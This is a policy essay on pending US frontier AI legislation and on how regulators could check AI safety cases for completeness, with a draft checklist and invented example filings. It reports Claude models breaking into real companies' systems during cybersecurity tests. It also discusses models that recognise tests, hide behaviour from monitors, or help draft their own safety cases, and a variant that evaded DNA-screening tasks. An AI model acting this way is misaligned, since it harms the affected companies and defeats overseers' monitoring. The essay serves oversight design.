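In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, in the U.S. House of Representatives. In September LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB9925*, listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since released a revised version. Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new bill, though the two are still talking.

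Most of the July bill's reporting rules resemble California's. A developer would publish a transparency report covering eleven subjects by the time it released a new model, and again after a "substantial modification." A substantial modification is a significant change in how the developer offers the model, such as releasing its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), that requires a new risk assessment. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set criteria in advance for which changes need a new filing.

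The Under Secretary would also have to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of enactment. For transparency reports, the bill mentions only rules on "approaches, formats, and procedures." The Under Secretary could therefore address cursory frameworks like xAI's more easily than cursory reports on individual models.

Another filing would work more like a gate, because a large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Under Secretary. The statement, filed with a fee, would contain only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and no safety information. Any official could check it in minutes, but the bill doesn't set a deadline for doing so or specify what happens if the Under Secretary considers a statement incomplete and the company disagrees. Those omissions matter even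 for such a simple form, because the company's right to operate depends on filing it.

The penalties are not simply proportional to each document's importance to safety. A developer whose transparency report lacked a required subject for 30 days could owe up to $30 million, because each day counts as a separate violation. The specific penalty for a missing disclosure statement is $10,000 a day, or $300,000 over the same period. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce either duty, and an order enforcing the disclosure rule could presumably stop a company from operating its models until it filed.

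The bill would require the largest developers to hire an "independent verification organization," an outside auditor that judges whether their risk management is adequate. The auditor would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at least every six months. A responsible official would have to certify that the report "does not omit any material information," so the auditor, rather than the government, would vouch for its completeness. The report would also have to describe any limits on what the auditor could see, which would let readers distinguish a test the auditor left out from one the developer prevented.

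The July bill contains a true license, but it is for auditors. An applicant would submit a plan describing its methods, how it would prescribe corrections, how it would keep up with new technology, any subcontractors, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary could grant the license only after finding every part adequate. An official could first check that all five parts are present and then judge whether they are good enough, much as the FDA does with a drug application. If Congress passed the bill as written, auditor licensing would be the most natural place for a completeness review.

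Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order against a model only on the ground of an imminent catastrophic risk, defined partly as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. A missing safety document would not by itself justify an order. This procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

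### Court orders and approval before release

Anthropic has proposed a narrower federal power than the FRONTIER Act would create. In June it called for mandatory independent testing and legal authority to block or delay dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026). Its draft bill, which Politico published in October, would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court to block a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The risk would have to be foreseeable, imminent and about as large as the FRONTIER Act requires. Evaluators would have to register with Commerce and report imminent risks within 72 hours, but would not need a license.

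Safety advocates objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws. Hashim and colleagues did not include the draft among the three serious frontier AI bills they described in December.

Of those three, only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, they write. Schiff introduced it on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Developers would need approval from a new regulator in the Commerce Department before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would evaluate the models.

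The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, outlined it on November 19 in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Officials would gather much of the evidence themselves, so a completeness check of the developer's file would cover less of what they needed. Most of these measures would not take effect for 18 months.

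Senators also considered letting the Commerce Secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A developer might well answer such a request with a safety case. Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that the Senate's bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of September.

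All pending bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will then control Congress.

### The filing duties compared

The table gives the status of each rule or proposal in early December 2026, except where it lists another month. The FRONTIER Act entries are based on the July text.

| Rule and status | Document | Recipient | Timing | Required contents | If something is missing |
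|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order (in force, voluntary) | None; the developer gives access to the model | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | None listed | No penalty |
| California (in force) | Transparency report | The public | By release | Uses, restrictions, risk assessments and results, outside evaluators' role | Up to $1 million per violation |
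| California (in force) | Summary of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Normally every three months | Results of the company's risk assessments | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York (from January 2027) and Illinois (enacted) | Transparency report; Illinois also requires an audit | The public | By release; audits separately | Much the same as California's report | Civil penalties |
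| EU code and AI Act (in force) | Model report | AI Office | By market launch, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Justification, risk analysis, safeguards, outside evaluations | Requests for more; fines for incomplete answers |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Transparency report | The public | By release | Eleven subjects, including risk assessments and results | Up to $1 million a day; court order |
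| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Disclosure statement | Under Secretary of Commerce | Before developing or operating a model; renewed yearly | Names, addresses, owners, contacts | $10,000 a day |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Auditor's report | Under Secretary and developer | At least every six months | Scope, limits, adequacy, weaknesses, corrections | The auditor can lose its license |
| Anthropic's draft (under revision in October) | Evaluator's warning | Commerce Department | Within 72 hours of finding an imminent risk | The risk | Not a ground for blocking the model |
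| MONITOR Act (introduced) | Request for approval | New regulator in Commerce | Before release | Independent evaluation | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evidence from government tests | Government evaluators | Before internal use or release | Evidence that the model meets federal standards | Commerce could block a dangerous release |

The disclosure statement, the auditor's certification and the AI Act's fines for incomplete answers all require completeness. California's list of required subjects does too, since leaving one out breaks the law. None of these rules requires an official to check the document by a fixed date, tell the developer what is missing, or treat the document as complete if the deadline passes.

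### With and without approval

The effect of a completeness review depends on whether the developer must wait for it before releasing the model. Suppose a developer files a report on March 1 without the results of its cyberattack tests. An official notices the omission on March 20, and the developer supplies the results on April 3. Under a disclosure law like California's, the model can go on sale on March 1. The public lacks the results for 33 days, and if the official was wrong to call the report incomplete, the developer has lost only some staff time.

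Now suppose the law requires approval and gives the regulator 90 days to decide once the file is complete. The decision is due on July 2 instead of May 30. The delay has spared reviewers part of a review they could not have finished if the official was right, but if not, the developer has lost 33 days of sales and could lose far more if the regulator found another gap in April. The rules on deadlines, closed lists and appeals are therefore essential under the MONITOR Act's approach but only useful under California's.

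A disclosure law also lacks some of the usual reasons for screening. Developers do not wait in a queue, so none can hold a place with an unfinished file, and the agency has no review deadline to meet. But staff could still check each new report within two or three weeks and publish a list of what is missing. Buyers, researchers and reporters would then know if a developer had left out, for example, its cyberattack results, and the developer could correct an honest mistake before anyone sought a penalty.

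The FRONTIER Act would require machine-readable summaries, so an agency could use software to find blank fields as soon as a report appeared. A person would still have to read the entries, as the European Chemicals Agency learned.

Complete files would also help in an emergency. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order restricting a model would lapse after at most 45 days, and the Secretary of Commerce would need written findings to replace it with a final one. Officials who already had the developer's risk assessments could spend that time examining them without having to request them first.

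## Writing a completeness checklist for an AI safety case

An agency that had to screen safety cases could draw on published research to write its checklist, and on the long risk reports that Anthropic has released since 2025, which are close to being safety cases. It could not copy the checklist from an existing AI law.

Most of the items can come from the parts of a safety case that Buhl and colleagues (2024) described. Clymer and colleagues (2024) sorted the arguments a developer might make into four kinds: that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Researchers have since written templates, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines as reusable blueprints for a safety case in a particular setting.

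A completeness checklist is simpler than a template. It is a set of questions for the screener, the official who does the completeness review. Each question should have the same answer whether or not the screener thinks the model is dangerous. The table lists eight proposed items, each with a related question that the screener should leave to substantive review.

| Item | The screener's question | The question for substantive review |
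|---|---|---|
| Model version and deployment scope | Is the version for release the one the developer tested? If not, does the file list the differences? | Could the differences change the results? |
| Safety claim and risk threshold | Does the file name the harm and state the acceptable level of risk, in numbers or defined words? | Is that level acceptable, and is the model below it? |
| Argument | Does every claim lead to narrower claims or to evidence, with a reason given for each step? | Are the reasons good? |
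| Evaluation reports | Does each test have a report with its method and full results, and do the totals match the summary? | Were the tests hard enough? |
| Safeguards | Does each safeguard in the argument have a test report and a list of the places where it operates? | Would it stop a skilled attacker, or a model that hides what it is doing? |
| Known objections | Does each recorded criticism have a reply? | Are the replies right, and did the critics miss anything? |
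| Assumptions and reopening events | Does the file list the assumptions, how the developer will monitor them, and what would reopen the case? | Are the assumptions realistic, and would the triggers come early enough? |
| Outside assessors' reports | Is every report there in full, with the assessor's access, payment and redactions? | Was the assessor competent and independent, and does its evidence support its conclusion? |

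### The model, the claim and the argument

One product name can cover several versions of a model, because developers often keep training after the first safety tests and add instructions, tools and filters at release. Suppose a developer tests a model for biological weapons risks on May 4, trains it for two more weeks and applies for approval on June 1. If each test report includes a hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if the files change, the screener can see that the tested version differs from the one submitted. The developer then has to list what changed, say which tests it repeated, and explain why the other results still apply. The screener checks that the developer has provided these details, and reviewers decide whether the extra training could have made the model more dangerous.

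Testing the released version is also not enough if the developer has been using earlier ones. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from the AI testing organization Apollo Research, argues that tests of the final version could not have caught several recent incidents because the problems arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from a company's internal use of a model long before release. A law would have to specify whether its license covers internal use. If it does, the file should list the versions staff use and what they use them for.

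A safety case may also cover models that do not exist yet. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reports in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic's first risk report, from 2025, applied to future models within a specified scope. A screener can check that the case states a limit on this scope, but it may take an expert to decide whether a new model falls within it.

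Questions about the claim and its threshold are harder to write. Developers tend to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found this when it scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies, all of which scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. A screener can easily spot an undefined "acceptable risk", which gives reviewers nothing to compare the evidence with.

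If a checklist required a numerical probability, developers would probably invent one. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can confidently bound the risk of losing control of AI, even over a period of months. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) instead describes the risk in words, as "very low, but not fully negligible." A checklist could accept a phrase like that if the safety case defined it and stated which results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

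The file should also show whether the threshold has changed since the last filing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on changes to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. A screener can confirm that the file includes the old wording, the new wording and a reason for the change. Reviewers then judge whether the reason is good or whether the company moved the limit because its models were about to reach it.

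The August report also lays out its argument so that a screener can follow it. Its section on misalignment, which means a model acting on aims its developers did not intend, has eight numbered claims. Claim 3, for example, is that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely, and four narrower claims support it. A screener could trace each claim to its evidence and mark any that had none. Tracing the claims would also catch any with evidence but no reasoning, like the one about cyberattacks that Feakins and colleagues criticized.

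Templates could save time, as the FDA's branching form does for devices. But Feakins and colleagues object to an earlier proposal to turn safety case arguments into hard standards, because safety cases exist to let developers fit the argument to the system. The checklist should therefore include an option for arguments that no template covers. Otherwise developers will choose the argument with the most convenient template instead of the one that best fits their model.

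### Tests and safeguards

A checklist that asks only for a "description of methods" would lead to disputes, because even careful evaluators differ on how much to include. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, supports publishing as much evidence as possible. Yet she notes that METR's report on an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had a methods appendix that left out the prompts and code. The checklist should name the details it requires: the version tested, the tools the model could use, the number of attempts, the scoring rule, and any results the developer left out, with the reason.

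The checklist should also define "raw results." *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how, after Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of test runs and then widened the search to roughly 481 million. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of those for Claude to examine more closely. No agency could read that much material, and attaching it all would make the file harder to review. A developer could instead file the score for every task, an index of the transcripts, and a promise to supply any that reviewers request. The screener would open a few entries to check that the links work.

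No screener can confirm that a developer has filed every relevant test. Anthropic's first search of its own records missed a set of transcripts, and the company found another break-in when it reviewed them. An agency could require a company official to certify, after reasonable inquiry, that the list of tests is complete, as companies do for air permits. Certification would make hiding a test a separate offense, although it would not reveal the missing test.

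For safeguards, the most useful check is to compare the list of places where the model runs with the list of places where the safeguard was tested. Apollo Research points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as on the model, including whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. Suppose a file lists three uses of a model: a public chatbot, a coding agent and internal research. The argument relies on a monitor that flags dangerous behavior, but the test report covers only the chatbot and the coding agent. The screener can mark the gap without knowing how good the monitor is. The developer can then test the monitor on internal research or revise the argument so that it doesn't rely on the monitor there.

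### Objections, later events and outside reports

Developers have already published some criticism of their own cases. Bowman and colleagues published their report with an internal review and a review by METR. The August 2026 report lists four limitations, one of which is that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also contains Claude's review of the assessment.

The screener numbers the criticisms and checks that each one has a reply. A reply is sufficient if it gives a reason for disagreeing or says that the developer has accepted the criticism and changed the claim. This resembles the FDA device center's rule that companies must show where they addressed earlier feedback. A developer that has to answer every criticism may ask for less of it, so the law would have to require at least one internal and one outside review.

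The triggers for reopening a case should include discoveries about past events. Anthropic's August report assesses the models the company had on July 15. In August the company discovered a January break-in involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. If the triggers covered only incidents that occur after approval, a discovery like this would not reopen the case, even though it could undermine an assumption behind the approval. A better trigger would be any evidence, whatever its date, that an assumption in the file is false.

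Outside assessors' reports need the most detail because assessors work under very different terms. For the October 2026 review discussed below, Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part, though it made no redactions. Under these terms, a developer could withhold an unfavorable report, so the file should list every assessment the developer commissioned, including unpublished ones. The screener can also check whether the assessor has declared any financial ties. Anthropic accepts in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

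Redactions can remove most of what makes a report useful. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose the existence of redactions and whether they mattered to its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

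A regulator should receive the report without redactions, and the public version should say whether anything important to its conclusions was redacted. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the participating companies had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. A screener can check that such a statement is present, but someone has to read the redacted material to know whether it is true.

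### The checklist against METR's reviews

The August report went to expert reviewers, so it can be used to test the checklist. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight." Their best guess was that the claim was right, but they had serious doubts about the case for it.

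METR has also reviewed what Anthropic wrote about automated research. In May, METR (2026) assessed the February risk report, including a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the company's models. METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive confidential data. The table applies the checklist to METR's main points from all three reviews.

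| METR's point | Would a screener catch it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| October: the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training | No | The report makes claims about both, and weighing them takes judgment |
| October: the report is "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" | No | The relevant claims are there, and the weakness is in the evidence |
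| October: Anthropic's methods might not detect a higher risk | Partly | A screener could ask whether the developer had tried the methods on a model with a known problem |
| October: examples withheld from the public suggest that monitoring is weaker than it looks | Partly | A list of redactions would show that the examples existed, but an expert had to read them |
| May: the summary of the staff survey counted a missing answer as a "no" | Yes, if the file includes the answers | The totals do not match |
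| May: the survey says little about the level of risk | No | Sample size and wording are visible, but their effect is a matter of judgment |
| May: the argument overlooks large speed-ups in AI research before full automation | Only if the regulator had listed that risk | Otherwise the screener has to decide which risks matter |
| November: the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold | No | METR relied on confidential data and on its judgment of what they meant |

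The checklist clearly catches one of the eight points, a small one. Suppose a company surveys 20 employees, of whom 17 answer "no," two answer "yes" and one leaves the question blank. If the summary reports 18 "no" answers, anyone with the 20 forms can find the mistake, and the company can correct it in a day. METR had larger doubts about the number of people surveyed, the framing of the questions, and whether the answers were well calibrated, which its own earlier research had shown is hard to achieve in such surveys. A screener could not have settled any of these doubts.

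METR sorts some of its criticisms under the headings "adequacy of information" and "analytical rigor," which sound like the FDA's filing issues and review issues. In the May review, METR put the miscounted answer under the first heading and the doubts about the survey under the second, which is how a screener and a reviewer would have divided them.

Access to confidential material mattered in the October review, but a regulator would normally have it because the developer would file the complete version. Expertise would be scarcer than access. The reviewers had to know what good monitoring looks like before they could learn anything from the withheld examples.

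The May review also shows why a weak file does not prove that a model is dangerous. METR thought that the February report's evidence was inadequate and that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because other evidence had appeared since the release of Claude Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests. A regulator that similarly knows more about a model than the developer put in the file should ask the developer to add the evidence, since no one else can check a case that relies on what officials happen to know.

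This is a hard test for a completeness check, because Anthropic's reports are among the most detailed that any developer publishes. A check for presence finds many more gaps in less detailed documents. Stelling and colleagues applied 65 criteria to each of the twelve companies' frameworks, checking for the presence of commitments, not their quality. The median score was 18 percent and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. Frameworks are not safety cases, and the scores date from 2025, but they suggest that many developers' first filings would have obvious gaps.

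The results of Stelling and colleagues are also a reason to keep checklists short. A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would have scored only 54 percent, so a regulator that required all 65 criteria for filing would have refused every company. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involved subjective judgment, even though they checked only whether each item was present. One reason may be that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" leave it unclear whether a company has committed to anything. A checklist can avoid some of this ambiguity by requiring records of what the developer has done instead of promises about what it will do.

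The checklist would be more useful after METR had made its criticisms. The item on known objections would require Anthropic to reply to each of the October points in its next filing. Even without understanding monitoring, the screener could see if the company had ignored a criticism of it.

### Whether a checklist turns safety cases into paperwork

The Nimrod Review (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, is the best-known warning about treating safety cases as paperwork. It examined the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire in the air over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The review found that the aircraft's safety case had been a missed chance to find the design flaws behind the fire. The people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as a box-ticking exercise.

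A checklist could encourage the same attitude, but the Nimrod case also had gaps that a screener could have seen without any knowledge of aircraft. When the manufacturer, BAE Systems, presented the work as finished, it had left more than 40 percent of the hazards "open" and more than 30 percent "unclassified." But a company can mark a hazard as closed by changing a word in a table, so a screener should look for a record of the work that closed each one, such as a test report or a design change.

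Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and discount evidence that it isn't. Engineers find more problems when their task is to show how the system could fail. A completeness check doesn't correct this bias if it only confirms that the supporting evidence is there. The checklist item on objections helps somewhat, since it puts the evidence against the claim in the same file.

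Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with shorter "risk cases." Clymer and colleagues instead suggested that a regulator review the developer's safety case alongside a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence and other authorities considered risk cases and rejected them. This is a reason to be cautious about requiring a second full document, but a weaker reason not to require developers to record and answer criticism, which good safety engineers already do.

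Some AI researchers think safety cases distract from better work. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, worries that they have bad "epistemic effects" and would rather see developers concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues discuss his concern and reply that a safety case done properly is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. On this view, a screener should check when the documents were written. If every document in the file dates from the two weeks before the application, the developer probably wrote its case after deciding to release the model. The screener should not refuse the application because of the dates, but could note them for the reviewers.

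Cotra raises the strongest doubt about timing. She argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are still too vague to verify, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She thinks the field most needs more and better evidence, from investigations that work like science and start with open questions. If she is right, a regulator that demanded polished arguments in 2027 would get documents that make the science look more settled than it is.

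Her objection counts most against the items on the argument and the threshold, which could produce false confidence. The items on test results, incidents and outside reports would give officials more evidence, which is what she wants. An agency could apply the argument and threshold items lightly at first, accepting any argument that a reader can follow and any threshold that the developer has defined, and tighten them as the science improves. It could also let developers attach reports they had already written, so that staff who understand the model do not spend months reformatting them.

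### Files that AI can draft

A completeness check works partly because filling in a file takes effort. A company that has done no tests has to leave the section blank or write something evasive. A person can spot either fairly easily, as with the token entries in Europe's charcoal registrations.

AI removes much of that effort. A developer's own model can write a plausible section on every checklist item in minutes, in the right format and with consistent terms, and can answer each criticism politely and at length. It can also make the parts of a file agree with each other, so comparing two lists is a weaker test of whether anyone did the work. Reviewers can still take a missing section as a sign that something is wrong, but they can no longer infer from a full set of sections that people thought about them.

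Banning developers from using AI to draft safety cases would not help, because officials could not enforce the ban and many honest developers would lose a useful tool. AI can find omissions before a company files, so filings should have fewer accidental gaps. For the same reason, a fall in refused filings would be weaker evidence that developers are learning than it was for generic drug companies.

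A better response is to rely less on text and more on separate records. A developer can generate a description of a test that never happened, but forging the log of a run, with its dates, costs and model hash, is harder and is plainly fraud. Outside assessors can send their reports directly to the regulator so the developer can't rewrite them. Each test report can name the person responsible, and the screener can call a few of those people to confirm that they ran the test and know where the results are, without asking whether the test was a good one.

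Staff can also use AI to trace every claim to its evidence, open every link and compare every total in a file of several hundred pages. A person working to a deadline would check only a sample. AI will sometimes report gaps that aren't there, so a person should confirm each one before the agency refuses a file.

The file should also list which sections AI drafted and whether the model under review was one of the drafters. If the case argues that the model might deceive people but safeguards would catch it, reviewers need to know whether that model helped describe the safeguards. Claude's review of Anthropic's risk assessment is easy to evaluate in this respect because it has its own labeled section. Without a disclosure rule, the same model could have shaped the rest of a file and a screener would be unable to tell.

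## Three example filings, and when screening saves more than it costs

To test the checklist, suppose a licensing law is in force in 2028 and three invented developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each file a safety case on March 6. The agency has ten calendar days to decide whether each file is complete, and if it misses that deadline, the file counts as complete. By day 4, staff must tell the developer about any gap the developer might be able to fix quickly, and the developer has until day 8 to respond. The substantive review takes up to 90 days from the day the agency receives the last missing item.

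| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | No biological-risk evaluation report | Tests run on an earlier version of the model | Every item present, but a weak argument |
| Notice on March 10 | Send the report by March 14 | Send comparison tests by March 14 | None |
| Developer's answer | The report isn't ready | Sends the tests on March 14 | – |
| Decision on March 16 | Refused | Accepted | Accepted, with a concern noted |
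| Next step | Sends the report on March 27; accepted March 30 | Substantive review | Substantive review |
| License decision due | June 25 | June 12 | June 4 |
| Result | Approved | Approved, after reviewers look into a higher biology score | Denied on April 3 |

### The missing report

Alder argues that its model can't help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The summary quotes scores from a biological-risk evaluation, but the report itself is not in the file. If someone had forgotten to attach it, Alder could have sent it on March 10 and lost four days. But the outside testers are still writing it, so on March 16 the agency sends this letter:

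> We have not begun substantive review, so we have not judged whether your model is safe. Claim 2 of your safety case relies on a biological-risk evaluation, but the file does not contain the evaluation report (checklist item 4). Please send the full report, including its methods and results. You do not need to resend anything else. If you believe the file is already complete, you may require us to review it as it stands.

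The screener can write this letter without knowing any biology, but the checklist has to specify what a full report contains. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' published reports with the STREAM reporting standard. All the reports were weaker on some items, such as examples of the test material and a detailed list of elicitation conditions (what the testers did to get the model's best performance).

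The report must also identify which variant of the model produced each score. *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, by the outside biosecurity group SecureBio, says that a variant of the OpenAI model without refusal training set a new high score on a task that involved evading DNA order screening. The launch candidate, which had safeguards, refused the task. A screener who saw only one of those results could not tell whether it reflected the model's capability or its refusal behavior.

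The refusal delays Alder's decision by 21 days. Reviewers could have started on the other chapters while waiting for the report, which might have been quicker for a gap this short. But the agency would risk the report arriving late or forcing Alder to rewrite the rest of its case.

### Tests of an earlier version

Birch tested its model on February 4, trained it for two more weeks and applied to release the later version. Its file lists the changes and states that the extra training "did not affect dangerous capabilities," but Birch repeated none of the tests. The file would pass the checklist in the previous section because Birch disclosed the difference and gave a reason why the old results still apply.

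There is a good case for refusing Birch's filing. It contains no test results for the model that Birch wants to sell, so the evidence is arguably missing rather than weak. The FDA treats a similar gap in drug applications as a filing issue. Companies often change a drug's formulation between the main trials and the market. They are allowed to, but they have to show that the body absorbs both versions in the same way, and a lack of data comparing the two is the first ground for refusal on the clinical pharmacology checklist.

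A mismatch is also hard to catch later. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to their models. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that customers were using the model described in the safety documents. The study covered only public information, and a regulator could demand more. But if officials don't compare the versions at filing, nobody may ever compare them.

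The case for accepting the file is that two weeks of training may change nothing important, and judging whether it did takes expertise. Mismatches are also common. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that the company ran all its evaluations on a "near-final release checkpoint," a version of the model saved during training. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives results for the final version unless otherwise stated, but outside testers had an early one. SecureBio saw several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol and reported on one that "was stated to be" the representative launch candidate.

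A rule that required an exact match could even make models less safe. If testers found a way around Birch's safeguards and Birch trained the model to block it, the fix would produce a new version and invalidate every test. Birch would then have a reason to leave the weakness unfixed until after approval.

The best answer is probably to allow a mismatch but require a comparison. The agency would publish a short set of tests, and a developer that changed its model after the main evaluation would run them on both versions. The screener would check only that the results are there. In this example the agency has such a rule, so its March 10 notice reads:

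> Your test reports describe the February 4 version, and you have applied to release a later one. By March 14, please send results for both versions on the published comparison tests. We will accept the file whatever the results are.

*RADE* (2026), a paper on deploying language models safely, proposes one possible measure of drift, which is how often two versions handle the same request differently, for example when one answers and the other refuses. If Birch runs 2,000 requests through both versions and the outcome changes for 30 of them, the drift is 1.5 percent. The paper points out that a change may be an improvement, and that the measure misses any change in the content of an answer. If both versions answer a question about viruses but the new one gives better instructions, the measure records no drift.

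The comparison therefore has to include some of the original capability tests. Birch's biology score rose from 41 to 47 percent. The screener accepts the file and points out the increase to the reviewers, who decide whether it matters.

This solution is less exact than the FDA's. Drug companies can compare two formulations by measuring how much of the drug reaches the blood, but AI developers have no agreed measurement that shows two models are equally dangerous. Reviewers can use the comparison between models as evidence, but they may still ask for the full set of tests.

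Even when the version codes match, the behavior may differ. Abraham and Bucknall note that a company can change a model's behavior through its instructions, filters or routing (which decides which model handles a request) without changing the model itself. The comparison rule should cover those changes too. If the agency had not published a comparison rule before Birch filed, the screener should accept the file and pass the problem to the reviewers, since refusing it would enforce a requirement Birch could not have known about.

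### The weak argument

Cedar concedes that its model could help an attacker but argues that its monitor would stop any misuse. The file has every item on the checklist. The test report shows that two people spent three days trying to defeat the monitor and failed. The screener, who used to run such tests, thinks this is nowhere near enough, but accepts the file:

> Your file is complete, and substantive review began on March 6. This is not a finding that your model is safe. Staff have noted one concern for the reviewers. Two people tested the monitor for three days, which may be too little to support claim 1. You may respond now, but you do not have to.

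Refusing Cedar's filing at screening would decide the main question in its case, how much testing is enough, without a substantive review. That is a reason to send the filing on, even if doing so looks wasteful when the screener is right. If the agency wants a minimum, such as three independent teams, it can add that to the checklist for future applicants.

The agency also doesn't have to spend 90 days on a hopeless argument. In the example, reviewers agree with the screener and deny the license after four weeks. Cedar gets a decision on the merits, with reasons, and can appeal it.

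### What the check saves

Suppose a completeness check takes c hours, a full review takes R hours, and staff rightly refuse a share r of filings. Checking N filings then takes N × c hours, and the refusals save r × N × R hours of review. Screening therefore saves more time than it takes when r is greater than c/R.

All the figures that follow are invented. If a check takes 20 staff-days and a full review takes 400, screening breaks even when the agency rightly refuses 5 percent of filings (20/400). Suppose the agency receives 20 filings in a year and rightly refuses four. The 20 checks take 400 staff-days and the refusals save 1,600, for a net saving of 1,200 staff-days, enough for three more full reviews. Checking the four files again when they come back would take at most another 80 staff-days.

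The formula overstates the savings from the check because it assumes reviewers would otherwise waste all 400 days on each incomplete file. They would probably notice the gap partway through, and some of their work would still be useful once the developer filled it. If only a quarter of each review was wasted, the four refusals would save 400 staff-days, the same amount of time the checks take. The break-even point would then be 20 percent. So the agency needs to know how much work an incomplete file wastes, which is harder to measure than the total time a review takes.

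### What wrongful refusals cost

Suppose staff miss a gap in one of the other 16 filings, and the remaining 15 are sound, meaning that they contain everything reviewers need. If staff wrongly refuse one in 20 sound filings, they will make an average of 0.75 such mistakes a year. If each mistake takes 60 days to correct, the expected delay is 45 days a year.

Developers and their customers bear that cost, so it doesn't appear in the agency's accounts. If a staff-day costs $1,500, the 1,200 days saved are worth $1.8 million, and false refusals outweigh that saving when each day of delay costs more than $40,000. A popular model could easily earn more than that in a day, although some of the sales would only be postponed. On these numbers, saving reviewers' time is a poor reason to screen unless the agency can correct its mistakes quickly. An appeal that took 10 days instead of 60 would cut the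 expected delay to 7.5 days a year and raise the break-even point to $240,000 a day.

The start of the review clock matters even more. In the example, the 90-day clock for a complete file starts the day it arrives, so the check adds no delay. If the clock started after the ten-day check, the check would add 200 days of delay across the 20 filings, more than four times the delay from false refusals.

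### Deterrence and small numbers

The formula also omits deterrence. Suppose that after two years of screening, only 5 percent of filings are incomplete and refused. Developers might go back to filing four incomplete cases a year if the agency dropped the check, even though it now appears to save nothing. The FDA's refusal rate for generic drugs has fallen to about 3 percent, and a reader can't tell from that figure alone whether the screen is no longer useful or is the reason the applications are complete.

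The right baseline is the number of incomplete files that developers would send if nobody checked, but an agency can't observe that number once screening has begun. A trial period without refusals would give a rough estimate, though developers would probably already be preparing for screening with refusals.

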